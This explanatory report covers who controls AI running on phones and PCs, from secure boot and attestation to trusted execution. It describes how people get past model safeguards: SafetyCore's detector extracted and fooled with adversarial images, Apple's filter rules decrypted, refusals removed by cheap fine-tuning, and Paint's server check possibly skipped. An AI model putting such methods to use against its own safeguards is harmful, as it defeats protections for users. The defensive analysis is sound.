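# Physical security of AI hardware in consumer devices, and who controls it

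## What is edge AI hardware, and what does controlling it mean?

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on an edge device, meaning the machine where the data originates, such as a phone, a car, a security camera or a home computer, rather than on servers in a data centre. The hardware is ordinary consumer electronics plus an accelerator, which is a chip or part of a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Graphics processors (GPUs) and the neural processing units (NPUs) inside phones are both accelerators. Edge devices rarely train models themselves. A developer trains the model elsewhere, perhaps on a large server, then compresses it so that a small device can run it (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*). Running a trained model is called inference.

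Local inference gives quicker answers, works without a network and keeps personal data on the device, but it has to run on much less power. *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, puts phones at 2 to 20 watts and data-centre systems at 700 watts to 600 kilowatts. The most important difference for security is custody. A data centre has locked doors and staff, whereas anyone who buys a phone can take it home and open, measure and alter it.

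### A phone from power-on to answer

In a recent iPhone with Apple's built-in assistant, for example, the main chip combines a general-purpose processor, an accelerator that Apple calls the Neural Engine, and dedicated security parts. Apple's *Hardware security overview* lists encryption engines and a separate component called the Secure Enclave among these security parts. The phone also has working memory, which loses its contents when the power is off, and flash storage, which keeps them. Firmware is the low-level software that starts the device and runs its components, while the operating system manages files and apps. The AI model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers learned during training. Anyone who copies that file can run the model on other machines and change it.

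Two cryptographic tools protect all this, and both use keys, which are long numbers. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A digital signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't hide the file's contents. The maker computes the signature from the file with a secret signing key, and any device can check it with the matching public key. The public key can go into every phone because it can't produce signatures. If someone alters a single bit of the file, the check fails. Whoever holds the signing key therefore decides which software the device accepts.

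An iPhone or iPad checks its software each time it starts, in a sequence called secure boot. The processor first runs the Boot ROM, a small program fixed in the chip at the factory that nobody can rewrite. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the Boot ROM holds an Apple public key and uses it to check the next program, iBoot, before letting it load. iBoot then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system. The Secure Enclave and the cellular modem check their own software in the same way. If iBoot cannot verify the next step, the device stops in recovery mode, and the owner must connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings.

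A newly started phone already contains many AI models that its owner never opens. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, counted 320 model files on a virtual test device running iOS 26.1. These models sort text messages, predict when charging should finish, rank contacts and analyse photographs. Apple ships and updates all of them. Some are built into the operating system and change only when it does, some are variants delivered separately for comparison tests, and others download on demand.

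The assistant needs a larger model. In June 2026, Apple introduced two language models for its devices, one with 3 billion weights and one with 20 billion for its most capable hardware. The larger one doesn't fit in a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps all of it in flash storage. For each request, a small selector network picks and loads the groups of weights that suit the prompt, so 1 to 4 billion weights are active at a time.

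*Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) outlines how Apple's system handles a request, based on a trace made on a Mac. An app can reach the model only through an Apple software interface. A system service then passes the request to two separate processes. One holds two safety models of 300 million weights each, which screen the request. The other turns the text into numbered fragments, selects the weights and runs the computation on the Neural Engine. The system log also contains references to a list of forbidden output fragments and further checks on the answer. If the task is too hard for the device, an app can send it to Apple's servers. Simon observed all this from outside, through logs and file reads, and inferred what the safety models do from their names. The details may also differ on a phone. The memory use is clearer. Shortly after a long request, the two processes held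 2.0 GiB, including 0.7 GiB for the safety process.

Software safeguards are restrictions that code or the model itself enforces, such as content filters, feature locks and the model's trained refusals.

Android phones work similarly. Apps can reach Gemini Nano, Google's on-device model, only through a system service called AICore. Google says AICore has built-in safety filters and distributes and updates the model.

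### What consumer devices run in late 2026

Gemini Nano alone was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) reported that the newest generation comes in a fast version and a fuller one. That generation reaches far fewer people. In late August, Google listed seven phones that supported it.

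Owners can also install models of their choice. *Intelligence at pocket scale* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested 41 compressed models on an iPhone 17 Pro, which has 12 GB of memory, and 33 ran. One with 2.6 billion weights took 8.0 seconds to read a prompt of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) and write 256 in reply, using 2.3 GB of memory. It also solved more than 90% of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Models with 9 billion weights needed 6.9 GB, which leaves little for the rest of the phone. The tests left out long, multi-step office and programming tasks because models of this size rarely finish them.

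Compression keeps raising that limit. A model with 27 billion weights takes about 54 GB when each weight occupies 16 bits. PrismML cut each weight to an average of 1.125 bits (*Announcing Bonsai 27B*, 2026), which brings the file down to 3.9 GB, small enough for the same iPhone. Laptops and home workstations have more memory and power, so they can run larger models with less drastic compression.

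When an iPhone owner installs a model inside an app, the built-in assistant's filters don't apply to it, but the model still runs on an operating system that only Apple can sign. The owner controls which model runs in the app but not the operating system, so we need to distinguish between kinds of control.

### The powers that make up control

On an iPhone, the holder of Apple's signing key decides which code runs. An owner may choose apps freely and still have no say over the kernel those apps run on.

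The ability to read what is on the device is a separate form of control, which a signature does not restrict. Agyemang's team collected 1,137 model files and fragments from Apple devices and system images and found readable weights in 368, with no encryption that their analysis tool could detect. A few of those cases rest on a loose test, since some of the files contained samples of identical values, but most also pass a stricter one. Apple's seal on the system files protects them from alteration but was never meant to hide them.

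Control also includes deciding which features are switched on. Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (August 2026) noted that Samsung's newest folding phones supported the same Gemini Nano 4 model as Google's Pixel 11, but only the Pixels offered two of the features built on it, a voice-typing tool and a widget maker. Whether the reason was technical or commercial, Samsung's customers could not turn these features on in the settings.

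Updating is the power to replace software or weights later. Google's *About Android AICore* explains that the service installs new model versions in the background and keeps the old one for up to three days, so that the phone can revert automatically, without the owner's approval, if the new one fails. Simon found a similar lack of user control on the Mac, where users cannot keep the model at a particular version or tune it.

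Revoking means withdrawing something already granted, such as a key, an account or the right to receive updates. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* that a company can cut a device off from future updates and keys, but it cannot recall weights that someone has already extracted.

The last power is remote attestation, which means proving the device's condition to someone elsewhere. The device sends a signed report of its hardware and the software it is running. A model developer can require this report before releasing the weights or the key that decrypts them. The report is useful only if the owner cannot forge it, so here too someone else puts the signing key in the chip and the owner does not have it.

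Five parties have a claim on these powers: the owner, the device maker, the model developer, the app maker and the state. One company can fill several roles. Apple makes the iPhone and supplies its model, which it built with Google, while Gemini Nano on a Samsung phone is Google's model. The table shows how these powers are usually divided on a locked phone. It generalises from the cases above and common practice, and individual countries and products differ.

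| Power | Owner | Device maker | Model developer | App maker | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which code runs | Apps only | Yes, by signing | Only through the maker | Own app | Indirectly, by law |
| Read data and weights | Own data; built-in weights only by extracting them | Its own weights; personal data if the device sends them | Its own weights | Data the owner shares with the app | By legal order, where someone can comply |
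| Switch features on or off | Within the settings | Yes | By agreement with the maker | In its own app | Can require or forbid them |
| Update | Can often delay | Yes | Supplies new weights | Own app | Can require fixes |
| Revoke | Can delete apps and erase the device | Yes | Can withhold new models or keys | Can close accounts | Can bar sales |
| Prove the device's state | Cannot forge the proof | Yes, through keys in the chip | Can demand proof | Can demand proof | Rarely involved so far |

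The maker's column has the most entries, and on a phone the maker's control rests largely on the signing key. The owner of a home computer, by contrast, can usually install another operating system, load any model whose weights are public, remove the filters and refuse every update.

The security consultancy NCC Group made a related distinction in a study for Google, *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024). The manufacturer chooses the device's AI service in a closed integration, while the user chooses it in an open one. NCC Group warned that closed designs make customers dependent on one vendor. Customers can't switch if that vendor is slow to repair a flaw, and a flaw in shared software exposes everyone who uses it. NCC Group acknowledged that such failures had not yet appeared in AI products and based its argument on older cases in cloud services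 and networking. Who should hold these powers is a separate dispute, which is hard to understand without knowing what each party is defending against.

### Attackers and what they are after

Oesch and colleagues, who work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, sort attackers by the access they have:

- A1, input and query access. The attacker chooses what the model receives and observes what the device puts out. Someone who holds altered road signs up to a car's camera and watches how the car reacts needs nothing more.
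- A2, software control. The attacker commands an app, a driver or the whole operating system, but not the protected areas of the chip. Malware with administrator rights fits here, and so does an owner who has removed the phone's restrictions.
- A3, device capture. The attacker holds the device and can read its storage, use the connectors that engineers left for testing, measure its power use or radio emissions, and attempt some fault injection, which means disturbing the chip so that it makes a useful error. A stolen doorbell camera on a workbench is a typical case.
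- A4, laboratory access. The attacker can also strip the packaging from a chip and place fine probes on its circuits, as a specialist firm or an intelligence service might.

The attacker profiles overlap, because some faults can be triggered by software alone and a person holding a phone does not automatically control its protected areas. Oesch and colleagues also want any claim of security to include the attacker's resources: the number of queries or measurements, the time and equipment, and the number of captured devices. A claim that a device is "secure against A3" means little if the test lasted only an afternoon. The researchers treat a stolen signing key and a compromised supply chain as separate scenarios, because either would let an attacker impersonate the manufacturer.

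Their five security goals cover what an attack could compromise. Confidentiality applies to the model and its keys, and it fails when a competitor copies the weights out of a camera. Integrity means that the model, its settings and its updates are the ones the developer approved. Agyemang and colleagues broke integrity on a test device that they had first unlocked. Changing 16 bytes in one weight file reversed a prediction model's output on seven of eight test inputs.

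Correct execution is another goal, because an untouched model can still give a wrong result if someone tampers with the camera image before it reaches the model or the answer after it leaves. The fourth goal combines robustness against deceptive inputs with protection of the training data. Agyemang's team demonstrated a robustness failure in Apple's Indian-English message filter, though they had to use a substitute for one part of it. Inserting invisible characters into text messages changed the filter's label for 13 of 20, and no lock on the hardware would have prevented this.

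The fifth goal is to contain a break-in and recover from it across a whole fleet of devices. Oesch and colleagues cite the camera company Verkada, where weak passwords and poor network controls let hackers access live feeds from 150,000 customer cameras in 2021. The hackers did not need physical access to the cameras. Recovery measures can also be dangerous, since a false alarm that shuts down a working heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack.

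None of the four profiles specifies who the attacker is. It could be a thief, as the term "device capture" suggests, or someone who bought the phone in a shop. The buyer has the same access as a thief, has unlimited time, and can buy a second phone if the first one breaks. The owner and the maker both want to stop a thief from reading the owner's messages and photographs. But when the protection keeps the maker's weights secret, or enforces a filter or a feature lock, it may be meant to stop the lawful owner.

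The two studies of Apple's models show that lawful owners can act very differently. Simon did not open any model files because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering. Agyemang's team extracted hundreds of models from their own devices and from publicly available system images. They published their analysis but withheld the weights as Apple's property. A competitor could use the same tools and steps to extract those weights for a rival product.

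## Why do software safeguards fail on a device the attacker holds?

A software safeguard consists of stored instructions and data, like the program it restricts. Suppose a messaging app blurs nude pictures. It uses a model file to score each incoming picture, and a few lines of code blur the picture if the score passes a threshold. The model file and the code are in the phone's storage and, while they run, in its memory.

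The app depends on the operating system to fetch the model file, assign memory and deliver the picture, so anyone who controls the operating system can get past the filter without finding an input that the model misclassifies. They can copy the model file and study it. They can change the threshold, or the code that applies it, so that the phone never blurs anything. They can also leave the filter unchanged and give it a harmless photograph instead of the real picture. A tamper check in the app doesn't help much, because it runs on the same operating system and the attacker can change it too.

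The operating system in turn depends on the firmware that loads it, and the firmware depends on the chip. Ross Anderson concludes in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, that an attacker "can simply change the software" on a computer that doesn't resist physical tampering. He describes a cash machine as basically a PC in a safe, but a phone or doorbell camera has no safe around it.

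Holding a device doesn't always give someone control over its software. Only Apple can sign an iPhone's operating system, so the owner can't normally change the layer beneath an app's filter. To change it, they need a mistake in the signed software or a physical attack on the start-up checks, such as fault injection. The owner of an ordinary home computer doesn't need such a mistake, because they usually have administrator rights from the first day.

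### Why encryption doesn't settle the matter

Encrypting the model file moves the attack from the stored file to the running program. Encryption protects a stolen phone well because the thief doesn't know the passcode, but a safeguard aimed at the owner has to work while the owner is using the phone. If it also has to work offline, the device must hold everything needed to decrypt the model, including the key, and must produce a readable copy when the model runs.

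Anderson describes the same weakness in disk encryption. Some computers keep the disk key in a dedicated security chip. If the chip only limits password guesses and then copies the master key into main memory, an attacker can look for the key there.

App makers on Apple's platforms can encrypt their models too. In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, Pastuszak (2026) explains how Apple's developer tools combine standard AES encryption with FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, and how to reach the models at run time with debugging tools. Downloading the model again for each use has the same limit, because a readable copy must still be in memory.

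Encryption still makes attacks harder, because someone with only a copy of the phone's storage gets nothing readable, and any other attacker has to take control of a running process. A stronger design would decrypt and run the model inside a TEE, the isolated area of the processor, but this has its own difficulties.

### SafetyCore: taking a filter out of a phone

Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android system service, in November 2024. Other apps can use it to check whether a picture contains sensitive content such as nudity. Google Messages uses the result to blur sensitive pictures and show a warning. The detector runs on the phone so that private pictures don't have to go to a server.

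Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) describe in *Breaking SafetyCore* how they extracted the detector from a Pixel 6 running Android 15. They work for Skyld AI, a French company that sells protection for AI models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that unprotected models are easy to steal. But they give enough detail for others to check their method.

The team found the model with little effort. Ordinary software reaches a phone as machine instructions, which take skill to interpret, but an AI model usually arrives as a data file that a separate program, the inference engine, reads and runs. Developers use a handful of these engines, most of them open source, so their file formats are public. The team searched SafetyCore's downloaded files without running anything and recognised the model by the marker that identifies Google's TensorFlow Lite format.

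Google had not encrypted SafetyCore's model file, so Guyomard and colleagues could extract the model without intercepting it as it loaded. They argue that encryption would not have been enough, because someone with privileged access to the phone can intercept the model as the engine loads it, but their study does not demonstrate this.

The file stored its weights as small whole numbers to save memory. This compression doesn't hide the weights, because the file must also contain the scale and offset needed to convert the numbers back. With a scale of 0.02 and an offset of 10, a stored 60 stands for 0.02 × (60 − 10), or 1. The team rebuilt an approximate full-precision copy this way and saw no significant difference from the original.

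They then worked out what the model did by feeding it pictures. The model takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns four numbers. Some of these were above 0.5 for explicit pictures, while all were below 0.5 for harmless ones.

An attacker with a working copy of the model can use the mathematics of training to make it give wrong answers. During training, a developer calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how to adjust each pixel to increase the error. The attack program took fewer than 30 lines of code. Because a picture has so many pixels, changes too small for a person to notice can together change the model's answer.

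The team altered three harmless pictures and sent them to an Android phone, where Google Messages blurred all three. They write that the same method can make an explicit picture pass as harmless, but they left out that demonstration for ethical reasons. They conclude that an attacker can completely bypass the filter with any picture. This broad claim rests on weak evidence, because the three published examples only show harmless pictures being blurred and the study gives no success rate over a larger set. The attack is also limited in practice because ordinary JPEG compression removes part of the alteration, and a picture that works on one version of the model may not work on the next.

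The team tried to use the extracted file to reconstruct what the training pictures looked like, but failed, probably because the pictures were too varied.

The most important consequence is that an attacker can target phones they have never touched. Google ships the same model to every Android device, so an attacker can study the copy on their own phone and then send altered pictures to someone else. This can work even if the recipient's phone is fully updated and hasn't been tampered with. It is close to a class break, an attack that, once found, works on every device of the same design. A lock on the recipient's phone can't prevent it, and a lock on the attacker's phone helps only if it keeps the model secret.

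### The rule files behind Apple's assistant

Apple encrypted some of the rules that govern its on-device models. In 2025 a programmer known as BlueFalconHD published readable versions of them in *Decrypted Generative Model Safety Files for Apple Intelligence*, a repository that also includes a decryption script and information on retrieving the key. The device has to read the rules to apply them, so encryption alone could not keep them from a determined owner.

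Someone who knows what a filter blocks can search for wording it misses, and can do so in private, without triggering the filter hundreds of times. But publishing the files didn't switch off the filter on anyone's phone. To change the rules on a locked iPhone, an owner would still have to get past Apple's control of the operating system. Agyemang's team likewise unlocked their test device before altering a model.

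The rule files are also only part of the protection. Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), lists content filtering as one of several safeguards. One of the separate safety models that Simon observed might still catch wording that gets past the rules, or the main model might refuse the request. The decryption proves that Apple could not keep these rules secret on a device in someone else's hands, but measuring how much harmful output that allows would require tests of the whole system.

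Secrecy may not have been worth much here anyway, because a filter that works only while nobody knows its rules is fragile. Publishing the rules also lets outsiders judge whether Apple's choices are sensible. Secrecy matters more to a developer whose product is the model weights.

### When the developer publishes the weights

Many developers let anyone download the weights of their models, and these are the models that owners install on phones and home computers. An attacker doesn't have to break into a device to get the weights, and locking a phone doesn't protect them, because the owner can copy the same weights to a desktop computer and work on them there.

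Trained refusal is the safeguard that ships with the model's weights. A developer shows the model many harmful requests and trains it to decline them. An owner can train it again to comply through fine-tuning, which needs far less computing than the original training. One popular method, LoRA, adjusts only a small fraction of the weights.

*AI Goes Off the Grid* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reviews how little money and computing it takes to remove a model's safety restrictions. One team spent less than $200 to remove nearly all the restrictions from models of up to 70 billion weights. Another used 100 examples and one hour on a single consumer graphics card to make Meta's Llama 2 comply with almost all the unsafe requests it had previously refused. Neither team's models lost much general ability.

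Sokhansanj also describes a model that someone had fine-tuned on a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, quickly took it down, but people could still get it elsewhere. Outsiders also can't see what owners do on their own machines.

Sokhansanj argues that the privacy and freedom that make local models useful also prevent anyone from enforcing safeguards on them. A hospital can use a local model to remove patients' names from X-ray reports without sending the reports to another company. Lawyers can avoid the risk that a provider's logs expose confidential conversations with clients. Commercial services also sometimes refuse legitimate questions about education or politics, and someone running a local model can remove such restrictions.

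### Can training make refusals last?

Researchers have spent several years trying to make refusals survive fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic test so far, tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion weights against nine attacks. Five of the models had special defences against tampering. For each combination of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, much as a persistent attacker would.

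The researchers measured harm on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines whether a model complies with a dangerous request and how specific and convincing its answer is. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, an attack could count as successful even if it left the model agreeing to everything but too damaged to help anyone. When the researchers ignored the condition, one model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

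All 21 models failed, with at least one attack bringing each above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The more sophisticated method of fine-tuning on harmful examples built around jailbreak prompts averaged 0.84, only slightly above the 0.82 for plain fine-tuning on harmful examples. Even fine-tuning on harmless material weakened the refusals somewhat, so an owner adapting a model to their work can damage its safeguards by accident.

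One defence, TAR, lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, against 0.45 for the undefended one. Other defences did better when the team deliberately weakened the attack by limiting fine-tuning to 64 steps with 2% harmful data. Under those limits, a tuned version of Booster cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. But an owner has no reason to stop at 64 steps, and against the full attack, no version of the defences in that comparison kept the score below 0.82.

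The models in the main test were small, but phones and laptops run models of this size. In a shorter trial, Hossain and colleagues also attacked models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, using 64 harmful examples. The attacks reached 0.86 and 0.93 on these models, so their larger size did not protect them.

*TamperBench* covers only models that contain dangerous knowledge and refuse to share it. A developer could instead try to remove the knowledge, which researchers call unlearning, or make the model resist learning it later. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing unlearning methods can prevent later learning. The researchers took a small model that had not been trained on certain facts about 20 authors and applied four methods meant to block that subject. They then fine-tuned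 it on other facts about the same authors.

With one safeguard method in place, new training raised a measure of how much forbidden material the model could reproduce from 0.112 to 0.326. With another, the measure rose from 0.032 to 0.257. This happens because these methods reduce what the model currently produces but don't control how strongly new training can change it. Two models that give identical answers can still learn a forbidden subject at very different speeds.

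Li and colleagues therefore interfere with the learning process. They train a throwaway copy of the model on the forbidden subject to find the internal units that change most. In the model they intend to release, they push those units into a range where they barely respond to small changes, so that little of the training signal gets through. In their experiments on several model families, this method resisted later training better than older unlearning methods.

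That is a real improvement, but it gives the developer no lasting control. The owner has the whole file and can change the network's weights and structure, including, in principle, the units that block the signal. The defence may also be less durable than reported. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, designers of earlier defences often report that their methods survive thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best ones last only several hundred.

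If training can't make a safeguard permanent, every machine capable of running the copied weights would need a built-in lock. It would restrict what all owners may run, which is a much larger step than protecting one company's product.

### Keeping the check on a server

A company that controls the whole product can also run the model on the device but keep the check on its own servers, where the device's owner can't read or alter the rules.

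Microsoft uses the name Copilot+ PCs for Windows computers with a powerful NPU. When Paint generates images on these computers, the NPU creates them locally while Microsoft's cloud servers filter the content, according to Microsoft's support page. Users must sign in with a Microsoft account and stay connected to the internet. Microsoft's *Expanding Copilot+ PC experiences across AMD, Intel and Snapdragon-powered devices* (2025) had already listed both requirements.

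Filtering requests on its own servers lets Microsoft change the rules within minutes, without waiting for anyone to install an update. Microsoft can also notice when one account sends many harmful requests, and it warns that repeated abuse may lead to suspension. Someone testing a filter on their own computer can try thousands of variations without anyone knowing.

With this safeguard, users lose the privacy and independence that local models are supposed to provide. Paint won't make a picture without internet access, even though the computer has the model and the chip to run it. Microsoft collects the user's prompts, along with device and user identifiers, to prevent abuse, although it says it doesn't store the input images or the results. A lawyer who chose a local model to keep a client's affairs out of other companies' logs would gain little.

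The software engineer Xusheng Li traced the process in more detail in 2026. Paint's model files are on the PC, as CyberInsider reported, but the program sends each prompt to Microsoft for approval before generating a picture. *Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud*, a commentary on Li's work, describes the rest of the process. The server returns a modified prompt and two single-use identifiers. The PC makes the picture and hides one identifier in its pixels. When the user saves the file, Paint uploads the picture so that Microsoft can sign a certificate of its origin.

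According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content*, Paint abandons the picture if it can't add the hidden mark, while Photos only records an error. The commentary found no public statement of how long Microsoft keeps records of these requests. Li did not see Microsoft's databases, so his work does not show that the company can trace a picture to a particular person.

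The same commentary claims that no large company leaves these controls on the device. Its comparison doesn't fully support this, since several of its examples also run the model in the cloud. Apple is closer to an exception. Its photo editing runs on the device and adds an invisible mark that users can't turn off, and the commentary reports no sign that Apple approves each request on a server. This avoids sending every prompt off the device, but it leaves more of the safeguard where an owner can examine it.

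Possession of the device also weakens a server check. Microsoft's rules are safe on its servers, but the model and the code that requests permission are both on the owner's computer. Someone who extracted the model could try to run it with other software that skips the check, because the server's approval is only a message and the model's arithmetic doesn't inherently depend on it. None of these accounts reports anyone doing this with Paint.

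The certificate of origin is harder to get around because Microsoft's servers sign it with a key that never reaches the PC. An owner who bypassed the check could perhaps make the picture but couldn't give it a valid Microsoft signature. A developer could protect the model in the same way by keeping some of the weights on the server, or by withholding the decryption key until the server approves. If some weights stay on the server, the model needs a network connection for every answer. Sending a key helps only if the device can use it without exposing it to the owner.

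The server must also verify what is sending the request. CyberInsider reported that Li reproduced Paint's requests to the moderation service himself. If the owner's software can imitate a request, that request is weak evidence that the real, unmodified program sent it. Before releasing a key, the server would need remote attestation, which depends on a signing key that the owner's software can't reach.

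## How does a hardware trust anchor work?

A hardware trust anchor, also called a root of trust, is the fixed code and keys in a chip from which every later security check starts. A device needs one to keep a signing key out of reach of the owner's software. Devices use the anchor to restrict which software runs and to prove to others what is running.

### From fuses to the operating system

The chip first needs a way to recognise the maker's signature. An iPhone has Apple's public key in its Boot ROM, while many other chips store only a hash of the maker's key. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same hash. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020), a guide to the security features of the processor designs in most phones, explains that on-chip storage is expensive and a hash takes less space than a key. The full key can sit in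 ordinary flash storage. An attacker could replace it, but the chip hashes whatever key it finds and rejects the key if the result doesn't match the stored hash.

The hash usually sits in fuses, tiny switches that the factory can set once and nobody can reset. Makers also use fuses to disable the debugging features that engineers needed during development. Other fuses hold a secret random key that is different for each chip. If all chips shared one key, extracting it from a single phone would expose every similar phone, a failure known as a class break. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, recent Apple chips generate this key internally during manufacture, so neither Apple nor its suppliers have a copy.

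The boot ROM runs first, so no earlier program can check it. Arm treats it as trustworthy anyway because it is read-only and sits inside the chip, where an attacker can't swap it. The maker can't correct a mistake in it either, which is a good reason to keep it small. The boot ROM loads and checks a second program, which sets up the working memory and then loads and checks the TEE's software and the main operating system.

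Android's *Use Verified Boot* describes a hash tree for files that are too large to check all at once. The phone's maker splits the data into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes, and continues until a single root hash remains. Only the root hash needs a signature. When the phone reads a block, it recomputes the few hashes between that block and the root. A developer could have the phone check a large file of weights the same way, piece by piece as it loads.

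Designers choose what happens when a check fails. In Arm's example of a phone, if the second program fails its check, the phone usually won't start. If the TEE's software fails, the phone could start without it and lose services such as key storage. If only the operating system fails, the maker could let it run but deny it features that depend on the TEE, such as copy-protected video. A maker could also restrict a built-in AI model this way, so that owners could install another operating system but would lose the model.

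Android phones also check data after start-up. If a phone finds a damaged block, it restarts, warns the owner and stops supplying damaged data to apps. The owner can still copy files off the phone or install a new system.

### Refusing old versions

A signature stays valid even after someone finds a flaw in the software it covers. If version 4 of a phone's firmware repairs a known flaw in version 3, an attacker could still reinstall version 3, because its signature would pass every check. The usual remedy is a counter in the chip that can only go up. Installing version 4 raises the counter, and the phone then rejects version 3.

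Counters also help against remote attackers. A flaw may give an attacker control of the running kernel, but only until the next restart. Android's engineers describe how the attacker could use that time to install an older system, restart into it, and exploit one of its known flaws to take permanent control. To prevent this, Android phones typically record the newest version in tamper-evident storage and refuse to start an older one.

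Apple's *Secure software updates* explains that Apple also checks versions on its own servers. Before installing a system, the device sends Apple the hashes of the system's parts, a random number and the chip's unique identification number. The server signs the request only if Apple still permits that version. The signature covers the chip's number, so the approval doesn't work on another device, and the random number prevents an attacker from reusing the approval later. Apple can therefore retire a version by no longer signing it. But nobody can update the device without contacting Apple, and an iPhone's owner can't return to a version Apple has retired.

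### Recording instead of blocking

Secure boot stops unapproved software from running. Measured boot lets it run but keeps a record of it. Each stage hashes the next program before starting it and adds this hash, called a measurement, to a register in protected hardware. On many PCs the register is in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component with its own keys. Software can't write a value of its choice into the register. It can only extend the existing value:

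new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. The register returns to its known starting value only when the computer restarts.

If someone installs an altered kernel, the previous program in the boot sequence measures it before running it, so the kernel's hash is already in the register when the kernel takes control. The kernel can add further measurements but can't remove its own. To return the register to the approved value, the attacker would have to break the hash function.

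All this depends on which component takes the first measurement. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, point out that a TPM doesn't collect measurements itself, so another component has to supply them. If an attacker controls the component that supplies the first one, the TPM will record and sign false values. Their example therefore starts with code in read-only memory, which measures the bootloader, which then measures the kernel. The document, better known as RFC 9334, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards.

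Measured boot can be less restrictive for owners. They can start any operating system on a home computer, but an unapproved one leaves a different record, and any key that depends on the approved record stays locked.

### Sealing a key to a recorded state

Hardware makes a sealed key available only when the measurements have particular values. A TPM can compare its registers with the required values before it releases a key. Apple's *Sealed Key Protection (SKP)* describes a system that calculates a key from the measurements instead, so there is no yes-or-no check for an attacker to skip. If someone changes the measured software or security settings, the calculation gives a different key, which can't decrypt the next key in the chain, and the files stay unreadable.

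Legitimate updates also change the measurements. Apple says some other systems require users to turn the protection off, update the firmware and then turn the protection back on, which gives an attacker an opportunity to tamper. In Apple's design, the signed update lists the measurements to expect afterwards, and the hardware encrypts the key for that future state while it can still access the key.

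A developer could seal the key for a model's weights in the same way, and the phone could then unlock the weights without a network connection. Anyone who started the phone with an altered system, or moved its storage to another phone, would have only an encrypted file. But sealing doesn't protect the readable copy of the weights in memory after the approved system unlocks them.

### What the security parts isolate

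Some consumer devices store and use these keys in an isolated part of the main processor, while others have a separate security processor for this.

| Part | What it isolates | Memory encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Arm TrustZone | A second set of software on the main processor | Not required by TrustZone; depends on the chip |
| Apple Secure Enclave | A separate processor with its own operating system | Yes, with checks against alteration and, from the A11 chip on, against replay |
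| TPM | Keys and measurement registers | Does not encrypt the computer's working memory |
| OpenTitan | A separate security processor and its keys | Scrambles its own on-chip memory |
| Caliptra | A security block inside a larger chip | Does not encrypt the larger chip's working memory |

TrustZone is Arm's technology for building a TEE. It gives one processor a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world, which runs a small operating system of its own. The same processor cores switch between the two. Every memory access carries a label, secure or non-secure, and circuits between the cores and memory prevent normal-world software from accessing secure areas. Secure-world software can access both secure and non-secure areas.

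TrustZone's barrier stops software, but it doesn't hide data from someone who measures the signals travelling to the memory chips. Arm warns that attackers can read or alter off-chip memory more easily than on-chip memory. The secure world typically has only a couple of hundred kilobytes of on-chip memory, which is enough for keys but far too little for a language model that takes up gigabytes.

Accelerators such as GPUs access memory on their own, and not all of them label their accesses correctly. A designer may have to assign such a part permanently to one world or add circuits that control what it can access. An NPU can run a model in secure memory only if it can work with that memory.

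The normal operating system also usually decides when the secure world runs. Arm notes that denying the secure world processor time only makes a service unavailable and doesn't leak its secrets. That is acceptable for a key store but a weakness for a content filter, because an owner who controls the operating system could never call the filter. For the filter to be effective, the secure world would also have to hold something the owner needs, such as the key to the model's weights.

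Linaro, which develops software for Arm chips, describes TrustZone's secure world as a single area that typically belongs to the platform vendor. A model developer would normally need that vendor's cooperation to use it. Arm's newer Realm Management Extension adds support for many isolated areas that don't trust each other, mainly for cloud computing. A November 2023 revision of Arm's system specification (2021) added Memory Encryption Contexts, which let these areas use different encryption keys.

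Apple's Secure Enclave has its own processor and boot ROM, but it uses a reserved part of the phone's ordinary memory. A circuit encrypts everything the Enclave writes there, with a key that changes at every start. It also stores an authentication tag with each block. If the data has been altered, the tag no longer matches and the Enclave stops accepting requests until the device restarts. An attacker might put back an old block with its old tag, which would still match. To prevent this, Apple adds a one-off number to each block and protects these numbers with a tree whose root is inside the Enclave.

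The Enclave can also use an accelerator, the Neural Engine. From the A14 chip on, the Neural Engine has a secure mode with its own encryption key, and the hardware clears the engine's state when it switches between ordinary and secure tasks. Apple uses this mode to turn images of a face or eyes into the mathematical form used to unlock the device. A consumer chip can therefore run a neural network under hardware protection, though a face-recognition model is much smaller than a language model. By contrast, the assistant that Simon traced on a Mac ran in processes of the main operating system.

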